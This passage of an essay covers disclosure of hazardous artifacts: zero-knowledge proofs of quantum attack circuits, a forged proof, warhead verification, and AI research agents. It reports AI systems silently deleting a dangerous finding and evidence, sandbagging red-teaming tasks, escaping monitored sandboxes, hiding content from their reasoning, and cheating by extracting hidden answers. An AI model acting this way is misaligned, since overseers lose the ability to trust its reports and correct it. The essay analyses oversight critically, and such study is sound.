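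Defenders may be slower than attackers to adopt AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools because they have no standard way to assure the tools' quality, a constraint that attackers do not share. It describes the overall balance between attackers and defenders as uncertain and partly dependent on who gets access to the models.

Landolt and colleagues studied access to AI models using a game between an attacker and a defender. In each round, an attacker with a working exploit does damage in proportion to the share of unpatched machines, which shrinks steadily once the patch ships. The defender has more steps to complete, since a patch must be tested and installed. Giving both sides the same better model did not help the defender and could leave it worse off, because the attacker still had fewer steps to complete. Giving the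 defender the model first did help. The estimates of each side's abilities came from a panel of language models, so the game is more useful for understanding why a head start matters than for predicting how long it should be. The same reasoning applies to a readable artifact that reaches everyone on the same day.

Software disclosure can still strongly favour defence under the right conditions. The HAWK attack is a nearly ideal case because the designers could withdraw the scheme before any product depended on it. Software that updates itself is reasonably close to that ideal. For devices that take months to receive an update, the old presumption in favour of publishing needs a new justification.

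### Why biology differs

In biology, fewer attackers can use a published design because doing so takes laboratory skill, but defenders have no quick repair. AI may widen the difference between biology and software. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect fields in which a computer can check the results to advance faster than those that depend on physical experiments. A programmer can test a repair in minutes, whereas a new medicine may need a decade of staged trials. They cite an estimate that bringing one drug to market costs $2.6 billion, and the inflation-adjusted cost has roughly doubled every nine years.

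Physical experiments slow attackers too, which is why beginners in the laboratory trial gained so little from AI. But attackers can skip the clinical trials that defenders must run to show that a treatment is safe and works.

In the formula, a dangerous biological design mainly raises the chance that trained groups with a laboratory will succeed. There are few such groups, so the expected number of extra successes may be small. But the share of people whom defenders can protect stays near zero for years, and each success could be catastrophic. Companies that make DNA to order could add the sequence to those they screen for, which is probably the closest thing to a patch. The discoverer can give them the sequence privately, so this does not require publishing the design.

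## Proving what an artifact does without showing it

People who withhold an artifact usually have to ask others to trust that it exists. With a zero-knowledge proof, they can show that it exists and meets its specification without revealing how to rebuild it. In March 2026 Google used this method for a result it considered too dangerous to publish in full. The result was genuine, but an outsider matched it within about two months.

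### How a proof can hide its reasons

Suppose Ana has two balls, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. Her friend Ben is colour-blind and suspects that they are the same. Ben takes one ball in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, and either swaps the balls or leaves them. When he brings them out, Ana tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls really differ, she is right every time. If they were the same she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be

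(1/2)^20 ≈ 1 in a million

Ben ends up practically certain that the balls differ, although he still has no idea which one is red.

He can't convince others by showing them a recording, because they might suspect that he and Ana had agreed on the swaps in advance. A proof meant for the public needs questions that nobody could have rigged. One solution, the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, computes the questions from the secret object, using a function that scrambles its input thoroughly. If the prover alters the object to make it pass, the questions change too.

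Software can now produce such proofs for almost any computation. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a program that reads two secret numbers and publishes their sum. The prover runs it on 2 and 3 inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a simulated computer that also generates a proof that every step followed the program. Anyone can check the proof to confirm that the secret numbers add up to 5, but they can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

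The published sum still reveals something about the two numbers. A reader who knows that both are positive integers has only four ordered pairs to consider. The term "zero knowledge" applies only to the proof, and the statement being proved can still reveal a good deal.

### Google's secret circuits

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin and Ethereum payments, web traffic and electronic passports. A user's private key is a very large number. Software computes the public key, a point on a curve, by adding a fixed starting point to itself that many times under a special rule for addition. This calculation is easy, but no ordinary computer can reverse it in any practical time. A large enough quantum computer could reverse it by running Shor's algorithm.

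Nobody has built a quantum computer that large. Researchers estimate the size needed by designing circuits, which are fixed lists of operations for a quantum computer. The resources a circuit requires depend mainly on how many logical qubits and Toffoli gates it uses. A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit of quantum memory made from hundreds of physical qubits, and Toffoli gates are the operations that take up most of the running time. *Why the Quantum Attack on ECC Keeps Getting Cheaper* (Ivezic, 2026) puts the public record in January 2026 at about 96 logical qubits.

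*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reports two circuits for the whole attack, one with at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and another with 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. It estimates that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run either in minutes, while earlier estimates called for nearly 20 times as many qubits. The machine could do half the work before receiving a public key, and then find the private key in about nine minutes with the faster circuit. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief could sometimes intercept a payment before it is recorded.

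People designed these circuits. Craig Gidney of Google recalled on his blog that he found the main improvement around mid-2025 (*The French have the Quantum Circuits*, 2026). The case therefore tests the proof method rather than AI authorship, but the method would work the same way for a circuit that an AI model wrote.

Shor's algorithm spends most of its effort adding points on the curve, so the researchers proved their claim about that operation alone. They wrote a checking program and ran it on each secret circuit inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine. The program did four things:

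1. It computed a fingerprint of the circuit and published it, which tied Google to that one circuit without showing it.
2. It used the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 test inputs.
3. It simulated the circuit on every input, checked the answers, and counted the qubits and Toffoli gates.
4. It confirmed that the counts stayed within the limits Google had announced.

Ordinary computers cannot simulate most large quantum circuits, but these circuits use a restricted set of operations that makes it possible. The limits were 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates for one circuit, and 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates for the other. A full attack needs 28 additions, each with 196,608 further gates for looking values up in a table. Anyone could therefore work out the total:

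28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608) ≈ 81 million

28 × (2,100,000 + 196,608) ≈ 64 million

Both are a little below the 90 and 70 million that Google announced.

Google kept the two circuits private and published everything else: the limits, the fingerprints, the proofs and the checking program. The number of tests determines what a sceptic could conclude from these. A circuit that was wrong for 1% of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with a probability of only

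0.99^9024 ≈ 2^−130

Cheating would require trying more circuits than any computer could test. If the checking program worked as intended, Google had a circuit within the limits that was correct for at least 99% of inputs. That is accurate enough for an attacker, because Shor's algorithm still works if a small share of the answers are wrong.

In *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, the consultancy Symbolic Software pointed out that the proof covers only one operation in the attack, and that Google had not explained how errors in 28 successive additions would combine. It also noted that the figure of 500,000 physical qubits assumes error rates achieved only on small machines, and that outsiders could not look for mistakes in the design or improve it. They could only verify the claim Google had chosen. Symbolic Software nevertheless advised all its clients to design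 new systems to withstand quantum computers, because preparing too late could permanently expose their secrets, while preparing too early would only cost money. Google wanted to persuade people to do this, and the proof was enough to persuade a reader who disliked the secrecy.

### A forged proof

The proofs were only as reliable as the program that checked them, and that program had bugs. Two weeks after the announcement, Trail of Bits produced a forged proof that passed Google's verification and seemed to beat both of Google's circuits. It reported 1,164 qubits, less than half as many total operations, and no Toffoli gates. One bug let Toffoli gates go uncounted, and another allowed steps that no quantum computer can perform. The circuit behind the forged proof actually used about six million Toffoli gates, more than twice as many as either of Google's, and would not have run on quantum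 hardware.

An expert would have doubted a count of zero. But Trail of Bits could have claimed any number, and a modest improvement on Google's figures would have looked like an ordinary scientific advance. Google fixed the bugs, and Babbush and colleagues noted the fix in a second version of their paper on 15 April. The bugs did not affect their own circuits.

Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs shift trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers, rather than removing the need for it. Tegmark and Omohundro had wanted verifiers short enough for people to check thoroughly. Google's program was harder to check, and its programmers had switched off some memory safety checks, presumably for speed, because proving each step of a computation takes a lot of computing power. Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google, while keeping the circuits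 secret, had published the checking program with good documentation.

(A quantum computer large enough to run the attack could also forge the proof, because the proof system relies on elliptic curves.)

### The secret comes out

At the beginning of June, the French researcher Schrottenloher published complete designs for comparable circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). These circuits need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and roughly 10% fewer Toffoli gates. Schrottenloher followed the field's usual practice of publishing enough for others to reproduce the result, and declined to debate Google's reasons for not doing so.

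Google had already published the key idea. The most resource-intensive part of adding two points is a multiplication, and a few months before the announcement, Google's researchers described a way to do it with less memory in a paper about an unrelated algorithm. Gidney compares secrets to lies, because keeping one means keeping another. Quantum circuits share the same basic parts, so hiding an improvement to one circuit requires hiding it in all the others. He and his colleagues knew that a reader of their earlier papers could work out what the proofs concealed, and they did not expect the secret to last the year.

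It is unclear how much the announcement hastened this. Gidney's improvement went unmatched for about nine months before the announcement and was matched only two months after it, which suggests that the news helped. But the paper with the key idea had been out for only a few of those nine months. Another team posted a related design within days of the announcement, too soon to have been a response, so other researchers were already working on the problem. Google might soon have lost its lead even if it had said nothing.

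### A contest against a public checker

In late May the blockchain company Eigen Labs opened a contest, ECDSA.Fail, to find circuits that add points on Bitcoin's curve with fewer resources. Gidney calls it a direct consequence of Google's paper, and the two projects share an author, Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation. The contest, described in *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026), scored each circuit by multiplying its number of qubits by its average number of Toffoli gates, and the lowest score won. The checker used Google's method, with 9,024 inputs derived from the circuit. People chose the direction, and AI agents (language models that can write code, run it and act on the results) did most of the work. The organisers published every circuit they accepted, so the next entrant could start from it.

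More than 100 people took part, and in eight weeks the organisers accepted over 400 improvements. The best score fell from 10.75 billion to 1.496 billion, a reduction of 86%. Google's better circuit would have scored 2.99 billion.

| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates per addition |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits (March) | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewer gates (March) | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
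| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits (June) | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates (June) | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Contest, best score on 26 July | 1,151 | 1.3 million |
| The same circuit, adapted for a full attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million |
| Contest, later best score | 1,321 | 0.95 million |

The contest task was slightly easier than a real attack because it supplied one of the two points as ordinary data. A real attack has to look that point up inside the quantum computation. Long and colleagues adapted their July winner to do this, which added 11 qubits and about 30% more gates. The adapted circuit still needed fewer qubits and gates than either of Google's circuits. By October there was an 893-qubit circuit within Google's gate limit, according to *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026).

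The agents adopted Google's key idea only after Schrottenloher had published it, although the contest was then a few days old and few people had joined. Most later changes were refinements. Of 400 accepted changes that Long and colleagues classified, 244 mainly trimmed unnecessary work and two replaced an algorithm. Later, however, an entrant working through agents combined two published ideas into a new method that cut the number of gates by 26% but used 15% more qubits. Nobody ran a comparison group without AI, and a follow-up paper, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026), acknowledges that the record "does not isolate an agent advantage".

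Another result from the autumn suggests that the agents can do more than refine existing designs. Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, had language models propose circuits for eight tasks while a separate program checked and scored them. In seven tasks, the models reduced both qubits and Toffoli gates below the best known figures. In the eighth, they found a new design for modular inversion, a kind of division that uses much of the resources in many elliptic-curve circuits.

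Automated search works well here, as it does for decompiling games, because a program can score every attempt. Anyone who publishes a zero-knowledge proof about an artifact also has to publish the checking program, which defines the goal precisely and which rivals can use to score their own attempts. Google's rivals also had a target, because they knew that 1,175 qubits was achievable.

Entrants also found a way to exploit the test. The inputs depend on the circuit's exact contents, so adding a few operations that cancel each other out produces a new set of inputs without changing what the circuit does. An entrant can repeat this until an imperfect circuit happens to make no mistakes. The best circuit in July was wrong on 0.192% of 100,000 fresh inputs, so its chance of passing any one set of tests was about

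(1 − 0.00192)^9024 ≈ 1 in 34 million

A computer can search through that many sets. Nineteen of the 400 accepted changes were mainly searches of this kind, and about half of the accepted changes that the researchers audited included one. The trick cannot hide an error rate of 1%, because that would take around 2^130 attempts, so it does not undermine Google's guarantee. But a circuit that gives 9,024 correct answers may still be flawed.

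### What the proof gave away

Google's proof belongs at level 2 on the scale of disclosure levels because it revealed a specification and measured performance. Outsiders normally have to take such figures on trust, so a rival might hesitate to spend a year trying to match a result that could be exaggerated. A proof removes that doubt for rivals as well as defenders.

Performance figures also contain clues about the method. Babbush and colleagues admitted that the wording of their statement revealed two design choices, but thought this harmless because recent work on the problem had used the same ones. Trail of Bits inferred a little more from the qubit totals. Circuits of one well-known type needed about 512 extra qubits to keep their central calculation reversible, as quantum computing requires. Google's totals were too small to include them, so anyone using that approach could tell that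 they had to reduce this number to match Google.

Gidney now believes that researchers should simply publish such results. He argues that announcing a secret attracts a lot of attention, especially in a field so small that publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem a hundredfold. He adds that people can sometimes solve a problem just because they know it has a solution. The mathematician George Dantzig solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Gidney's last reason is that a proof reveals who has the secret, though not the secret itself, so someone who wanted it badly enough could threaten or beat the discoverers.

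The hundredfold figure is a guess, but the contest's turnout gives it some support. The risk of violence is small while nobody has a quantum computer that could use the secret. If such a computer existed, the risk of violence would be the most serious of the three objections.

### Whether Google was right to try

The best case for Google's choice starts with how slow the repair will be. Software companies can usually fix a flaw within a few months and publish the details afterwards, but replacing elliptic-curve cryptography will take years, and some of what it protects may never move to anything safer. More than 1.7 million bitcoins are secured by an old type of lock that exposes the public key, and many of their owners may have lost their private keys. Defenders need to know what resources an attack would require so that they can plan, but they do not need the circuit. Babbush and Neven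 (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, added that unsupported estimates can themselves do harm, because a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence. A proof supported the estimate without showing criminals how to carry out the attack.

Gidney thinks it unlikely but possible that a dangerous quantum computer will exist within years. He accepts the worry that if one arrives early, companies that build hardware may not have replaced their cryptography in time, and published details could help attackers more than defenders.

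The argument for secrecy would be strong if outsiders had needed several years. Two months of secrecy prevents harm only if somebody could have used the circuits during that time, and the best quantum computers were more than ten times too small. The delay achieved almost nothing, but it also did little harm, since defenders had the figures they needed from the first day. Bischoff goes further in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* and says the secrecy backfired. That is plausible if the mystery attracted people who would have ignored an ordinary paper, but an ordinary paper would have given the same contestants the complete circuits in March.

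Babbush and Neven urged other research teams to follow their example, but competitors have reasons to do the opposite. The quantum-computer company IonQ has publicised what it says is the first fully compiled, end-to-end blueprint for breaking 256-bit elliptic-curve signatures.

Gidney's advice seems right for a result that skilled people can rebuild from published parts. A zero-knowledge proof might protect an artifact for much longer if the artifact depended on an idea with no related work in the literature. Its owner would need to be sure that no such work existed, and Google's researchers knew from the start that it did in their case, because they had written it themselves.

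### Confirming a warhead

Zero-knowledge proofs suit some physical objects better. Countries that agree to dismantle nuclear warheads need to show inspectors that the warheads they destroy are real. But inspectors who examined a warhead closely enough to be certain would learn how to build it. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid this in 2014. The survey *ZKPs* (2020) describes a version that uses film.

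When particles pass through a warhead onto film, they leave a shadow that reveals the warhead's internal structure. The host country therefore exposes the film to the opposite pattern beforehand. Suppose a warhead lets 300 particles through at one point and 800 at another. The host gives the film 700 particles at the first point and 200 at the second, so that both total 1,000 after the test. If the warhead is what the host expected, the inspectors see a uniform grey sheet.

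A dishonest host could try to prepare a film that suits a fake. To catch this, the inspectors compare the object being tested with one they already trust, such as a warhead taken from a working missile. The host supplies two sealed films, which should be identical, and the inspectors choose at random which goes behind which object. Half the time, a film made for the fake ends up behind the genuine warhead, and a shadow appears. If the inspectors repeat the test ten times with new films, a fake has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through. The test reveals nothing unless the host cheats, in which case it may expose part of a design.

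Researchers at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory later developed a system for comparing objects, according to the survey, and *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) came out of the same line of research. More recent work, such as *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), applies cryptography to the data that countries exchange about their arsenals.

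Most of what undermined Google's secret doesn't apply to warhead inspections. Everyone already knows that the warheads exist and roughly what they do, so confirming that two of them match doesn't give a rival a new goal to work toward. A would-be bomb builder also can't send the inspectors millions of trial designs and keep the ones that score best, as the contestants did with circuits. But the inspectors still have to trust whatever convinced them that the first warhead was real, because the test shows only that the second one matches it.

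### Harms that nobody specified

Google's statement was easy to write down because adding two points has one correct answer and gates can be counted. Most people who worry about an artifact want to know whether it does anything harmful, and a proof of that would first need an exact definition of harm.

Testing can miss rare behaviour even when the specification is good. A hidden program that misbehaves on one input in a million, perhaps because of a backdoor, would pass 9,024 random tests 99% of the time. A formal proof covers every input, and in principle an owner could run a proof verifier inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine to show that such a proof exists without revealing the program. The developer of Skalse's medical expert system could then prove to a hospital that the program never recommends homeopathy, while keeping its rules secret. But the proof would still be valid if the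 program recommended a dangerous dose of an ordinary medicine. A doctor reading the rules might notice the dose without having thought to look for it.

The owner could add doses to the specification, then drug interactions, and so on. For hazardous subjects this creates another problem, because people can rely on a proof only if they know what it checked. If the specification ruled out a list of toxic structures, the owner would have to publish the list or ask the public to trust it unseen. Someone looking for poisons could use a published list, much as they could use a safety rule by reversing it.

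A complete list of known poisons would still leave out a molecule that is toxic in a way nobody has discovered. A chemist who studied the molecule's structure might become suspicious, but someone with just the proof would learn only that the molecule was not on the list.

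## When the model leaves the hazard out

An owner who wants people to read an artifact can try to remove its dangerous part. The model that writes the artifact can leave that part out, or a separate filter can delete it afterwards. Readers can then study everything they receive, and the owner does not have to trust them with the hazard, but inspectors cannot examine the missing part either.

### Research agents with a dangerous discovery

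The physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and the next year filed a secret patent to keep the idea from spreading. *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested whether AI models would also hold back a dangerous discovery.

Each model played an autonomous research agent that had made and verified a discovery. The agent had to report its progress to an organisation and could send no other messages. According to the prompt, these reports often leaked to the military, and no human could make the discovery in a lifetime. The prompt never called the discovery dangerous. One version stated only that the agent had proved "polynomial factoring, verified on 4096-bit inputs". The model had to recognise for itself that a fast way to factor large numbers would break much of today's encryption.

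Each prompt covered one field (mathematics, biology or physics) and listed a main finding and two or three additional ones. The researchers tried eight main findings in each field, five of which were dual-use, meaning people could use them for good or harm. They kept the additional findings the same within each field.

GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of episodes, it both deleted the result and did not report it. In one mathematics episode, the agent deleted its only copy of the factoring proof, went through the routine files, and then reported only the ordinary findings. If the two percentages cover the same episodes, then in about 36% of them the model left the finding out of its report but kept it in its files, where an overseer could still find it.

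The other three models were OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. They rarely deleted the finding, and they noted every deletion in the report.

The scenario makes secrecy look unusually attractive because it assures the agent that no human could ever rediscover the result, so deleting it would contain the hazard for good. Real discoveries come with no such assurance, and outsiders matched Google's secret circuits in two months. The agent also had no private way to warn anyone. So although the percentages show that GPT-5.6 can hide a result from the people it works for without being told to, they are a poor guide to how often it would do so in ordinary work.

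Some evidence also comes from outside such role-play. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had quietly underperformed on AI safety research tasks such as red-teaming, in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that the company's monitors mostly missed this. A model may disclose what it withholds in one setting but not in another.

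### What a silent gap costs an inspector

Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 research tasks turn up something dangerous, and that the model silently leaves out 93 of those findings. The inspector receives 9,993 reports that mention nothing dangerous, and 93 of them conceal a finding. Before reading a report, the inspector should have put the chance of a dangerous finding at 1%. After reading one that mentions nothing dangerous, the inspector should put it at

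93 ÷ 9,993 ≈ 0.93%

The inspector has learned almost nothing from reading the report. If the model always said when it had left something out, a report with no finding and no such notice would mean there was nothing to find.

A gap also looks the same whatever the motive behind it. Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, had 16 models monitor messages at an invented company and told them to protect its profits and obey its chief executive. In the scenario, an employee found evidence of fraud, went to meet the chief executive in the basement, and then wrote that he was injured and trapped. The chief executive told the AI agent that he had dealt with the man permanently and asked it to delete the man's messages. Each model faced the scenario ten times, and the agents deleted evidence in 105 of the 160 runs, although four models never did.

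The prompt pushed those models toward the crime, while GPT-5.6 chose secrecy on its own, apparently to prevent harm. But someone who looked only at the remaining files would see no sign of a deletion in either case. An overseer who accepts silent deletion from a well-meaning model can't detect it in one with worse motives. In 85 of the 105 runs, the agent did write that it was protecting the company from evidence of fraud or violence, so an overseer who could read its reasoning would have known why the messages were missing.

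A model with good motives can also be wrong about what to hide. If somebody had found a fast way to factor large numbers, banks and governments would want to know at once so they could replace their encryption. If the model silently deletes something, nobody can overrule its decision because nobody knows it made one.

An open omission allows that correction. If the agent reports that it has withheld one finding as hazardous and kept a copy, an overseer can ask to see it, agree or disagree with the decision, and check the rest of the work in the meantime. Szilard's secret patent was an omission of this kind, because the patent office had a record of the chain reaction even though the public did not learn about it.

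Openness carries a risk because it discloses that a result exists, which is level 1 on the disclosure scale. In Kezin and colleagues' scenario, the military would have read the announcement too. The agent could reduce this risk by not naming the subject, and developers could reduce it further by giving the agent a private channel to a reviewer. As the scenario is written, GPT-5.6's silence may well have been the most effective way to keep the finding from the military, so developers have good reason not to put a model in that position.

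They should also ask the model to report any hazards it finds. In tests with messages hidden in source material, *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026) found that asking for reports changed whether models told people about the messages. In some cases, a model interpreted a hidden message and still did not mention it, so asking helps but does not guarantee a report.

Silent omission is easier to catch in a program than in a research report. If a specification requires a function and the model leaves it out, a verifier will reject the program. A report can't be checked this way because nobody can write a specification that lists the discoveries it ought to contain.

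### Automated checks on AI-written papers

A separate filter can decide what to remove, instead of the model that wrote the text. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents one for AI agents that carry out research in four stages: proposing an idea, running experiments, writing the paper and reviewing it. An earlier system, SafeScientist, had independent safety layers that did not share their findings, so a warning about a dangerous idea never reached the agents that ran the experiment and wrote the paper. SafeScientist also judged each action separately, although two database searches that each look routine can point to hazardous work when one follows the other.

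SciTrace keeps a running assessment of risk that is available to every stage, and it checks each action against everything the agent has done so far. The researchers tested it on 240 high-risk research tasks from six sciences. The table shows the share of these tasks that each system rejected.

| Model doing the research | No safety system | SafeScientist | SciTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 85% | 92% |
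| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 87% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2% | 88% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 95% |

SciTrace also caught 78.8% of the dangerous sequences of actions that single-step monitors had missed. When the researchers tested its two parts separately on the Qwen model, the shared assessment raised the rejection rate from 87% to 89.5%. Checking whole sequences left that rate almost unchanged but raised the share of safe actions from 78.1% to 89.7%.

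All the tasks behind these rejection rates were high-risk, so the rates don't show how much harmless research the system would block. Even the best result would let about 12 of 240 hazardous tasks through. The models are also old by late-2026 standards. The same model did both the research and the safety reasoning, so a model hiding something would have been checking its own work.

When SciTrace flags an action, it suggests a safer alternative instead of stopping the agent. This saves useful research, but it creates a further problem for inspectors, because the finished paper may read as if the agent had planned the safer experiment from the start. Readers would need the record of risk assessments to learn that the plan had changed.

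### Harmful detail in the reasoning

Many models work through a problem in words before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought or a reasoning trace, and it belongs at level 6 on the disclosure scale. It can contain hazardous detail that the answer leaves out, so a filter that checks only the answer can miss it. Anthropic, for example, published the reasoning behind its attack on AES.

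*TRACE* (2026), a set of tests for the safety of reasoning models, includes a clear example. The open-weight model Qwen3-8B refused to explain how to get round drug detection, but its reasoning had already outlined detailed ways to do it. *ReasoningShield* (2025) described such cases as occasional and attributed them to the model reflecting on its first thoughts and correcting itself. When that paper appeared, in May 2025, almost all reasoning models showed users their full traces, so a refusal did little to keep such details from them.

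It is harder to establish how often this happens. Counting unsafe traces and unsafe answers separately is not enough. Suppose that a test rated 30% of traces and 28% of answers as unsafe. If every unsafe answer followed an unsafe trace, the share of cases with an unsafe trace and a safe answer would be

30% − 28% = 2%

If none did, it would be 30%. Real figures are probably closer to the first case if *ReasoningShield* is right that such mismatches are occasional. Two of the four models in *TRACE* were also "abliterated", meaning altered to stop them from refusing, so the set as a whole does not represent ordinary models.

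*HarmThoughts* (2026) labelled each of the 56,931 sentences in 1,018 traces by whether it moved the model toward or away from helping with a harmful request. It included only traces that an earlier project had rated harmful or partly harmful, so it can help researchers find where the harm appears but not how common it is. Both *TRACE* and *HarmThoughts* used open-weight models, and the rate for the most capable models of late 2026 could be quite different.

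Even a low rate could matter for a company that publishes complete records of its models' work. At a rate of 1%, about ten in a thousand records would have reasoning that contains hazardous information left out of the final text.

### Why overseers still want the reasoning

A developer could avoid the problem by discarding the reasoning or training the model not to write hazardous thoughts down, but overseers would then lose one of their best sources of information. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argued that overseers can read a model's reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave, and that this method is imperfect and possibly fragile but worth preserving. In an OpenAI study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, a weak AI monitor oversaw a stronger agent better, and gained more from extra computing time, when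 it could read the agent's reasoning.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) still treats the reasoning as central. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one frontier model reviews another's actions and the reasoning it uses to plan them. AISI had interviewed 25 experts for a report in May. The summary of that report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, concludes that newer methods are not yet mature enough to make up for the likely decline of current ones. The alternatives include inspecting a model's internal numbers and watching only what it does.

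Monitoring only a model's actions has become less reliable. AISI told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. The figure for earlier models was below 15%. The Mythos model tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

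The reasoning is also becoming less informative. In the same set of tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working. AISI estimated that the hardest of these would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest that the best earlier model solved this way would take about six. Recent models were also better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had reported that this kind of control was reassuringly weak. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicted that models would become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grew more intelligent. It also found that reinforcement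 learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can increase a model's control over its reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that they had not expected some of the properties overseers rely on to weaken so quickly.

These results are a strong argument against training a model to keep hazards out of its reasoning. The model would learn to leave things out of the reasoning it writes down, which is the skill overseers least want it to have, and it might use that skill to conceal its own misbehaviour as well as dangerous chemistry. Filtering the text afterwards doesn't change how the model reasons.

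### A full record and a filtered one

The usual compromise is to keep two versions of the model's reasoning. Overseers read the full version, and users receive a summary or a version with the hazardous passages removed. This keeps most of the harmful detail from users and still lets overseers see why the model did what it did.

Filters for reasoning traces make mistakes, though. *ReasoningShield* found that existing moderation tools had difficulty spotting the risks in traces. One cause may be that dangerous and harmless sentences can use the same words. For instance, *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) classes a dictionary-style definition of a bomb as neutral, so a filter that deleted every sentence containing "bomb" would remove a lot of harmless text.

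Small error rates add up over a long record. If a record contains ten hazardous sentences, and a filter has a 95% chance of catching each one independently, its chance of catching all ten is

0.95^10 ≈ 60%

About four in ten such records would reach users with at least one hazardous sentence. If the filter also deletes 2% of harmless sentences by mistake, a 10,000-sentence record loses about 200 sentences that a user might have needed to check the work.

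The material left after filtering can also reveal what the filter removed. The bakery might publish its model's notes on the dough program but delete the sentence with the final rule. If the notes still describe twelve failed attempts to use the dough's temperature, followed by a request for the room's temperature, a competent rival can guess the rule.

A leak of the full record would be worse than a leak of the finished artifact, because the record includes the failed attempts and the reasons for them. Someone who had both the full and filtered versions could also compare them, as attackers compare software before and after a patch, to find the missing passages, which are the ones the developer considered dangerous. Developers can limit the damage by deleting full records after a time, but investigators may need those records to understand an incident discovered later.

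Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer removed information because it was hazardous or because it was embarrassing. OpenAI gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. However, METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its public summary. METR disclosed this at the top of the summary, but readers cannot know whether the review changed anything.

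OpenAI also publishes reports on its own models' misbehaviour. It released six in September 2026 under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The reports are useful, and the company could have kept the cases to itself. But because it chooses and describes the cases, a reader who suspects that it left out a worse one cannot rule that out from the reports.

Developers could make filtering easier to check by marking each deletion and giving a broad reason, such as "biology" or "personal data". They could also publish a fingerprint of the full record when the model finishes its work, as Google did for its secret circuits. An auditor who later received the record could confirm that nobody had altered it. The fingerprint would not show whether the deletions were justified. To judge that, the auditor would have to read the deleted passages, and would first need approval to read hazardous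 material.

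## Delaying, redacting and withholding publication

A developer that keeps a full record of a model's work still has to decide what the public may read and when. It can publish everything after a delay, publish a version without the dangerous parts, or publish nothing, sometimes because the law forbids publication. People tried all three long before AI models wrote programs and proofs. The best-documented cases involve software flaws, bird flu and the hydrogen bomb.

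### Telling the maintainers first

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the maintainers and sets a date for publishing it. The maintainers get time to prepare a patch, and the date gives them a reason not to put it off.

Anthropic follows this practice for the flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out the procedure:

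1. A model finds a possible flaw, and a human security researcher normally confirms that it is real.
2. Anthropic sends the maintainers a private report, with a suggested fix if it has one. If they don't reply within 15 days, it aims to bring in an outside coordinator.
3. The maintainers have 30 days to fix a critical or high-severity flaw and 45 days for any other. They can ask for 14 more days if they are making progress. If attackers are already using the flaw, the limit is seven days.
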